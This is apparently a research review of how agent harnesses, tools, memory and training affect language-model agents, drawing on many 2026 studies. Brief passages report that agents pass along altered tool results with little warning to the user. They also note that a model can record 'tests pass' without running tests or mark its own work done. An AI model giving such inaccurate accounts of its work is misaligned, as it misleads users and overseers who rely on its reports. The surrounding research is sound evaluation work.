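Gemini scored 38 and 29 percentage points lower with the longer prompts. All 18 of its failures with those prompts were answers in the wrong format, and it still solved every task that involved editing or repairing a single file. Cho suspects that the long procedures led Gemini to explain its work when the task required only structured data. If so, a program that extracts the data from the surrounding text could recover many of the lost answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored 40 points lower when Paturi and colleagues offered it a tool it didn't need, so it may be unusually sensitive to what surrounds a question.

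Twenty-four tasks are enough to show that extra instructions can badly hurt a capable model, since a drop of nine tasks is unlikely to be chance. They also show that a tiny model may need some structure but fail with more, as the smaller Qwen model did. However, they can't show how the effect changes with capability. The larger Qwen model solved only one more task with the strict prompt than with the light one. Model size is also a poor guide, because one two-billion-parameter model solved 22 tasks with the light prompt and another solved none.

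### Five harnesses on very small models

A stripped-down harness can require a more capable model than an elaborate one does. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran four models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters in five harnesses, including Mingbird, which they built for small models. The 18 tasks required the agent to produce files, which a program scored from 0 to 1.

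| Parameters | Mingbird | pi | OpenCode | goose | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 1.9 billion | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 3.7 billion | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 4.7 billion | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.15 |

mini-SWE-agent, which is competitive with full products when the model is strong, was nearly useless here. Every reply has to contain a shell command in a fixed format. The 0.75, 1.9 and 4.7 billion-parameter models repeatedly got the format wrong, which ended at least 15 of their 18 runs each.

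Mingbird's main feature is a set of six checks that run before it accepts a task as finished, but turning them off made no clear difference at any model size. Removing a rule against repeated tool calls mattered much more, lowering the smallest model's average by 0.41. Scores at this size vary a lot between reruns, but on eight tasks the agent produced a required file only when the rule was on, and there was no task where it did so only when the rule was off. In pi, which has no such rule, the smallest model sent the same failing directory-listing command 273 times, until its context was full.

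A larger model might rarely get stuck like this, which would make the rule unnecessary. But Wang and Huang tested the rule only with the smallest model, and their other results conflict on whether the harness matters more or less as models grow. The gap between the best and worst harness grows from 0.65 to 0.82, because mini-SWE-agent fails throughout while Mingbird improves. Mingbird's lead over goose shrinks from 0.48 to 0.25, partly because both get full marks on eight tasks with the largest model. Its lead over the best rival shrinks even more, to 0.08, because pi improves so quickly. They conclude that four model sizes can't settle the question.

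### Successive models from the same family

Hu and colleagues came closer to a test across model generations. They ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, with reasoning modes turned off.

On 300 software repairs from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with Qwen3.7-Max. With DeepSeek models, the lead was small for R1, larger for V3 and V3.1, and only 0.6 points for V4-Pro. V4-Pro solved only about a third of the tasks in either harness, so near-perfect scores don't explain the small lead. The drop for Qwen amounts to ten tasks and might be due to chance.

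The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a whole program. The older models did no better with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent, but OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5. Hu and colleagues suggest that only the stronger models could use the more complex harness effectively on these longer tasks.

They also added individual components to mini-SWE-agent and tested them with the two strongest models on ProgramBench. File tools raised the scores by 4.6 and 3.5 points, and subagents designed for this kind of task raised them by 5.9 and 4.5. Compressing the history lowered them by 4.9 and 3.9. A harness can therefore include tools that help a strong model and another component that hurts it. The agents with compression also took 41 and 62 percent fewer steps, so they may have stopped too early as well as lost information.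 These tests don't show whether any of the components mattered more or less to the older models.

Starace had predicted that the choice of harness would matter less to stronger models. On the easier GAIA questions, the gap between the best and worst harness shrank from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, but on the harder questions it was 26, 22 and 28. Opus scored about 80 percent or more in every harness on the easier questions, which left less room for differences. These figures exclude runs that failed because of the web service error. If those runs are counted as wrong answers, the gap no longer shrinks steadily on the easier questions either.

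### The newest models

The choice of harness seems to make almost no difference to how well Claude Opus 5.5 handles ordinary programming repairs. In tests by Liu and Han, it solved 95.1 percent of 391 tasks in Claude Code, 93.4 percent in OpenCode and 93.1 percent in mini-SWE-agent. But when a model fails only one task in fifteen, a better harness has little room to improve the results.

When scores are already high, gains are much harder to see than losses, so the result does count against the idea that a large harness becomes a burden as models improve. Claude Code scored 2.0 points above mini-SWE-agent with Opus 5.5, and 1.4 to 1.8 points below it with two much weaker Qwen models. This is the opposite of what we would expect if that idea were right, although the differences are small and Anthropic makes both Claude Code and Opus.

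The harness still matters a great deal on harder tasks. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5's scores on Terminal-Bench 4 varied by 27 points depending on the harness. The difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 probably doesn't explain the contrast with the repair tasks, because the two models did about equally well in Claude Code on the 45 hardest of those, solving 35 to 37 in every run.

Two studies tested both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and its replacement, V4.1-Flash. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether agents followed a bank's conduct rules in five harnesses, with 156 cases in each. The harness clearly affected V4-Flash but had no detectable effect on V4.1-Flash. Liu and Han instead found a larger gap between harnesses for the newer model on their 45 hardest programming tasks. V4-Flash solved 19 in OpenCode and 22 in mini-SWE-agent, while V4.1-Flash solved 27 in both of its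 OpenCode runs and 20 or 21 in mini-SWE-agent. Neither comparison is strong enough to show that the harness's effect changed between the two models. In the document-editing tests, tools hurt GPT-5.4 less than GPT-4.1. This is a hint that the loss can shrink as models improve, but those tests used only one simple harness.

### Models that train inside a harness

A newer model may use a tool well because its developer trained it with that tool. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the outputs that led to success more likely. If the model attempts those tasks inside a harness, its outputs include the harness's tool names and argument formats, so it learns these along with how to solve the tasks.

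In *Polar*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately in four harnesses. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved in each.

| Harness | Before training | After training in that harness |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8 | 26.4 |
| Claude Code | 29.8 | 34.6 |
| pi | 34.2 | 40.4 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6 | 35.2 |

Before training, the model did best in its own developer's harness and almost completely failed in Codex, probably because the tool schemas were unfamiliar. Training cut the gap between the best and worst harness from 31 points to 14. The problem in Codex was largely the model's lack of practice rather than Codex's design, but the scores from before training could not show this on their own.

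Training can also make a model less adaptable. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in a text game of household chores with 13 tools. It used a sparse harness that described each tool in one line, and a rich one that explained when each tool would work and, after every step, listed the valid tools and what the agent was carrying.

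Before any training, the richer harness helped the strongest model most. On chores that involved moving two objects, GPT-5 Mini's success rate rose from 17 to 61 percent, while two small Qwen models almost always failed in any harness. This supports the view that stronger models make better use of structure.

The researchers then trained the Qwen models and merged the 13 tools into five without changing what the agent could do. For example, `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. Although the prompt described the new tools, a 7-billion-parameter model trained in the sparse harness succeeded only 2.7 percent of the time, compared with 13.5 percent for the same model without training. With a different training method, 81 percent of the model's calls were malformed, including `GoToLocation("shelf 1")`, which used a tool that had never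 existed.

Training in the rich harness with the same method protected the model much better. After the change, about 96 percent of its calls were in a valid format, and its success rate fell from 86.9 to 69.6 percent. Adding the rich harness only after training recovered little of the benefit. The models were small and old, but Liu and Han cite a similar finding for programming agents. Models fine-tuned in one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while base models varied far less.

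Further training can remove such a loss. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026), a new harness offered better actions but at first lowered a trained model's success. More training in that harness produced the best agent in the study. The developers of KAT-Coder, a programming model, train it in several harnesses because, according to *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a model trained in only one comes to depend on details such as the order of its history and when the harness prompts it to reflect.

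Better tools can help a model even without training. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), a model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 52.2 to 54.2 percent when it received improved tools it had never trained with. Training with those tools brought larger gains, but scores then fell when the researchers took the tools away. A drop after removing a component may therefore mean that the model learned to rely on it, not that the task requires it.

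Some harnesses may be hard for a model to replace. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) considers harnesses that call a model repeatedly, for example to try an approach and backtrack if it fails. The model may be able to carry out each step but unable to represent the whole procedure, so reproducing it without the harness could take a larger model or more reasoning. A larger model might no longer need the harness on today's tasks but still need it on harder ones.

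### Repeating the same removals

To settle the question, researchers would remove the same components, one at a time, from harnesses running several successive models. The components could include file tools, history compression, a planning step and a menu of unneeded tools. Wang and Huang point out that the comparison should leave out any harness that fails at every model size, and that the tasks must stay difficult for the strongest model. They also recommend testing at least two model families at every size, or staying within one family.

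The study would need to be large. Detecting a five-point change in a component's effect between two models takes about twice as many tasks per model as detecting a five-point effect in one model, because the change is the difference between two uncertain estimates.

The researchers should also report a and b separately, since a small net effect can result from many rescued tasks and almost as many spoiled ones. Some successes turn into failures when the same tasks are simply rerun, so the researchers should compare b with the number of such changes between two runs without the component. They could also repeat the tests with the tools renamed and regrouped, as in the household game, to see how much the results depend on familiarity.

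If b stays the same while models improve, a component that once helped will eventually do harm, so developers should test removing it whenever they change models. If b falls on tasks that remain hard, better models are overcoming the problem. If b falls only when the tools have familiar names and formats, the loss is likely to return when a user connects a service the model has never seen.

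## Do the conditions for useful human tools hold for language models?

Studies of people suggest that an external aid is useful if it removes a hard step, saves more effort than it takes to use, remains intact when copied, stays up to date and lets someone see its errors, and if people use it when it would help. Experiments on language model agents now provide evidence on most of these conditions, though few were designed to compare agents with people.

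### The case that they hold

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of how engineers build agents. They start from Norman's idea that a shopping list replaces recalling the items with recognising them, which is easier, and argue that three parts of a harness do something similar for a model. A memory store means the model only has to recognise and use a past fact, not produce it from its training. A skill gives it a written method to follow, so it doesn't have to invent one. A protocol such as MCP gives it labelled fields to fill in, so it doesn't have to guess what format another program requires.

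Suppose a programming agent has to add a feature to a large repository, run the tests and open a pull request. Without aids, the prompt has to hold the layout of the code, the project's rules and the state of the work. Zhou and colleagues argue that project notes, a written workflow and tool schemas make the task easier for the same model.

The Amazon dock agent fits this account well, since it made fewer errors once it stopped writing new code for every decision. But Zhou and colleagues describe their reading of skills as mainly theoretical, and the account can explain failures as easily as successes. If an agent with a memory does badly, for example, the memories may have been outdated, too general or too detailed. To test the account, researchers would need to name the model's hard step in advance and count the errors there. The summariser that McClendon and colleagues added to their AppWorld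 agent failed by that standard, because the agent still lost its credentials almost as often as before.

Zhou and colleagues also accept that aids have drawbacks. Memories, skills and schemas compete for space in the same context, and with enough of them a model may put more effort into finding and coordinating its aids than into doing the task. In the experiments with unneeded tools, some models stopped answering questions they could answer without them, a problem people don't obviously have. Agents meet the copying condition when a program copies the text, but often not when the model rewrites it, as the damaged documents in DELEGATE-52 show.

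### A definition of external memory

If an aid really takes over some of an agent's work, a smaller agent with the aid should be able to match a larger one without it. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) build a mathematical definition on this idea in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, for agents that learn by trial and error. They call an observation o an artifact of a different observation o′ if seeing o guarantees that the agent saw o′ earlier:

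P(O at time t′ was o′ | O at time t is o) = 1, for some t′ before t.

In an example from Martin and colleagues, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. When she later sees the folded page, she knows she has already seen it unfolded, so she doesn't have to remember that. They prove that a history containing an artifact can omit at least one observation without losing any information about what comes next, because the artifact already implies the omitted observation.

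In slides with the same title, Martin (2026) gives a two-part definition of external memory. It compares agents of the same design in surroundings with artifacts and in a copy without them. Suppose an agent with capacity C, measured by its number of adjustable weights, achieves performance P with the artifacts. It has externalised memory if both of these are true:

1. Without the artifacts, some agent with more capacity than C does no better than P.
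2. Without the artifacts, every agent with capacity C or less does worse than P.

Together, these mean that the surroundings stand in for capacity the agent would otherwise need.

In the experiments, agents searched for a goal on a 13-by-13 grid and could see only nearby cells. When the shortest path was visible, a simple learner with 16 weights per action earned more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no path. By this measure, the path replaced up to 48 weights per action. But more weights also gave these learners a wider view, so the figure doesn't measure memory alone.

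Some simple learners did better even with a random path, or with one that led towards the goal and then veered away, apparently because they learned to use the marks as landmarks. The misleading path did not meet the test for any of the neural networks.

A language model's notes differ from these paths in three ways. Martin and colleagues define an artifact as certain, a restriction they acknowledge, whereas an agent can write "tests pass" without running any tests. The grid agents also had many thousands of steps to learn how useful a mark was, and they left or found their marks unintentionally. Martin and colleagues list as an open question whether such agents can deliberately make useful artifacts, as a model does when it takes notes.

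### When a tool returns a wrong result

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* tested whether agents can tell when a tool is wrong. The researchers gave 14 models a web search, a subagent that summarises documents and a program that runs code, then altered the part of each result that mattered. In one case, search results named Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one. In the code tests, the researchers multiplied or divided the numbers in the output by a factor of up to two, and reversed their sign in half of the problems.

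| Tool | Correct without the tool (%) | Gave the wrong result as the answer (%) | Did so on questions the model could answer alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Subagent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

Agents sometimes repeated search results even when they were absurd. When the researchers inserted answers to unrelated questions, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, agents repeated them 12.6 percent of the time. Stronger models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, each repeated plausible wrong search results about half the time.

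Trusting a search result over memory is often sensible for a model, because facts change after its training ends. Trusting the tool is harder to justify in the arithmetic tests, where the four GPT models solved 85 to 94 percent of the problems alone but gave the tool's wrong output as their answer on 49 to 60 percent of the problems they could solve.

When two Qwen models repeated a wrong calculation, their reasoning still contained the correct value 64 percent of the time for one model and 73 percent for the other. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2 percent of the answers that repeated a wrong result warned the user. The condition drawn from human teams, that errors become visible, is therefore not enough for agents, which also have to change their answer or tell someone.

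How an agent receives a result can matter as much as the result's content. In a test of six models, agents repeated wrong calculations 40.2 percent of the time when the code tool returned them, but 1.8 percent of the time when the user supplied the same output. The prompt for the tool version told agents to use the tool to solve the problem, so some of this difference may reflect obedience to the prompt rather than trust in the tool. For search results, the difference was only two percentage points.

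The researchers then tried adding instructions. The table shows averages for six models.

| Added instruction | Repeated wrong search results (%) | Repeated wrong summaries (%) | Repeated wrong calculations (%) | Accuracy with correct search results (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 39.0 | 40.2 | 94.2 |
| Compare the result with prior knowledge | 67.6 | 29.3 | 31.2 | 90.9 |
| Check a conflicting result another way | 70.0 | 35.2 | 30.4 | 94.2 |
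| Report any conflict to the user | 72.0 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 93.3 |

The instruction to compare reduced errors most for search, but it also made models doubt correct results. For search, the instruction gains at most 7.8 points when a result is wrong and loses 3.3 points when the result is correct. If a share w of results is wrong, the instruction is worth adding only if 7.8w is greater than 3.3(1 − w), which requires more than about 30 percent of results to be wrong. The instruction to check another way had no such drawback. Its small effect on search probably understates its value, because the researchers also altered the follow-up searches, so the agent could not find an independent source.

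Warning labels did little to stop the models from repeating wrong answers. When each search result carried a reliability label of "Low" and the prompt told the models to consider the label, they still repeated the wrong answer 70.3 percent of the time.

### When the answer is in the agent's own notes

An agent can also fail to use a correct record. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), one agent retrieved the up-to-date value it needed from memory in 55 difficult test episodes but acted on it in only 30 of them. Better retrieval barely changed this. Even with a complete transcript in context, agents ignored up to half of the stored facts on tasks that needed several of them.

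*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can draw new conclusions from what they have recorded. Each agent had 28 tools with meaningless names, such as `fn_d588`, and had to learn what they did by trying them, then complete five tasks in a row. In one version of the test, seven of the names switched to different functions between tasks. Each function's output format stayed the same, so the agent could still recognise which function it had called.

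An agent with good notes on what each function did can recover from such a switch in a few calls. Suppose A used to read files, B listed users and C tested a connection. After the switch, A tests a connection, B reads files and C lists users. The agent needs to read a file, so it calls A and gets a connection test. Its notes show that C used to do this, so C must now do something else, and the agent tries C next. C lists users, which B used to do, so the agent tries B, which reads the file.

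With seven names in the cycle, this method takes at most six extra calls, compared with an average of about 14 for trying names at random. Each task needs four functions, and the chance that at least one has moved is 70.8 percent. The expected number of extra calls per task is therefore 0.708 × 6, or about 4.25.

In practice, the switches added about 19 actions per task for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 21 for Claude Sonnet 5. Toh and colleagues report a larger gap, but their calculation also counts actions the agents needed even without the switches. Some of the added actions came from gaps in the agents' knowledge, since they had successfully used only 21 or 22 of the 28 functions by the end of the first task.

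The agents' choices give more direct evidence. After discovering that a name had changed, Gemini called the next name in the chain within three actions 11.0 percent of the time, compared with 10.8 percent expected from random choice. Claude did so 14.1 percent of the time, slightly above chance. More reasoning reduced Claude's failed searches but did not make it follow the chain more often.

Toh and colleagues also gave four models a lasting record of tools and procedures that the models could update. With the switches, this raised the share of runs that completed all five tasks by an average of 14 percentage points. Gemini repeated far fewer calls, but it still followed the chain only 12.8 percent of the time, which isn't distinguishable from chance. The record helped the models look things up but didn't lead them to the more efficient method. Toh and colleagues didn't test people, who might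 easily miss it too.

### How a model's notes differ from a person's

A note on paper takes up none of a person's memory until they look at it, and then a glance may be enough. A model can use a note only when its text is in the context, alongside the instructions and the work. A file on disk takes up no context until the agent reads it, but then the text stays there until the harness removes it. If the file changes, the old text remains in the context, as with the outdated listing of primes.py.

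Many good human aids also rely on perception. Pilots can see whether a needle touches a speed bug, and players can see that a cup would spill. A model that receives only text gets a ticked box as tokens, just as it gets a sentence saying that a job is finished. The closest equivalent to a perceptual aid may be a program that does the hard comparison outside the model and returns a short result.

People get better at using an aid with practice. A model starts each run with the same weights, so it has to read the instructions again every time, unless its developer trains it with the aid or the harness saves lessons from earlier runs. Training can matter a great deal, as it did for the small Qwen model that at first almost always failed in Codex. Because using a tool doesn't change the weights, it also can't cause a model's own abilities to fade, as a driver's sense of direction might.

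Agents may also have fewer clues that a record is out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 scenarios in which a later event makes a stored memory invalid without anyone saying so. If a user mentions moving to another city, for example, their saved route to work is probably wrong. Models often accepted outdated assumptions in a user's question and had trouble recognising that one change should affect related memories.

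In one of Toh and colleagues' runs, Qwen 3.6 27B used a tool to search for files, and the tool's name then switched to another function. The agent kept calling the old name and blamed its search patterns for the empty results. The officers of the Royal Majesty made the same kind of mistake, but a ship's officer can look out of the window. An agent sees only what its harness supplies, so the harness has to put dates on records or compare them with their source.

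Pilots have to remember to consult a checklist, but a harness can put one in the model's context at the right moment, so the model doesn't have to remember to look. The model may still ignore the checklist, just as the agents with correct memories ignored those memories.

### One task list, two versions

Zhou and colleagues expect agents' plans to become lasting objects that agents and people can inspect and revise, instead of text that disappears with the context. For example, an agent that has to convert 40 source files to a new date library, which is too much work for one context, could keep a task list in a file.

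In the version that should help, a program searches the repository and writes a list with one short line for each file that still uses the old library. The harness shows the model the next three lines. After the model converts a file, the program runs that file's tests and marks its line as done only if they pass. The program rebuilds the list at the start of every session.

In the version that should make the agent less reliable, the model writes the list from what it remembers of the repository, with a paragraph of advice about each file. The harness includes the whole list in every call. After each file, the model decides whether the work is done and writes out the complete list again.

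| Condition | Version that should help | Version that should hurt | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a hard step | The program finds the files and keeps the agent's place | The model still has to find the files | Partly tested: a ledger helped small models plan trips, though one of them needed written lessons as well |
| Costs less than it saves | About 60 tokens per call | About 6,000 tokens per call | Mostly analogy; the tests used filler text and tool menus |
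| Survives copying | The program changes one line | The model rewrites every entry | Tested on documents and stored lessons |
| Keeps up with the world | The program rebuilds the list each session | The list omits files that colleagues add later | Partly tested, with switched tool names and outdated memories |
| Lets someone see its errors | Tests check each entry | The model accepts its own "done" | Tested with altered tool results |
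| The agent uses it when it helps | The next lines appear automatically | The next line is among 40 paragraphs | Partly tested, with stored facts and tool records |

The rewriting could do damage even if errors were rare. Suppose each rewrite has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dropping any given entry. The agent rewrites the list 39 times before it reaches the last file, and it copies waiting entries 780 times in total. The chance that at least one file disappears before its turn is 1 − 0.999⁷⁸⁰, or about 54 percent. This error rate is invented, and DELEGATE-52 suggests that real losses would more often come from a few large failures than from single missing lines.

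Only the trip-planning ledger closely resembles a task list, so the other predictions extrapolate from different kinds of record. To test them, researchers could start with the helpful version of the task list and change one feature at a time. They could also mark an unconverted file as done and count how often the agent notices. The experiments with altered tool results suggest that the agent would often miss the error, or notice it and continue anyway.

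This job may not need a list at all. A capable agent that lost its place could search the repository again for files that still use the old library. The files themselves would then serve as its external memory, and they would be more reliable than a list, which can be out of date or wrongly mark a file "done". A list should help more when finished work leaves no trace, such as when an agent checks 40 contracts and most need no changes.
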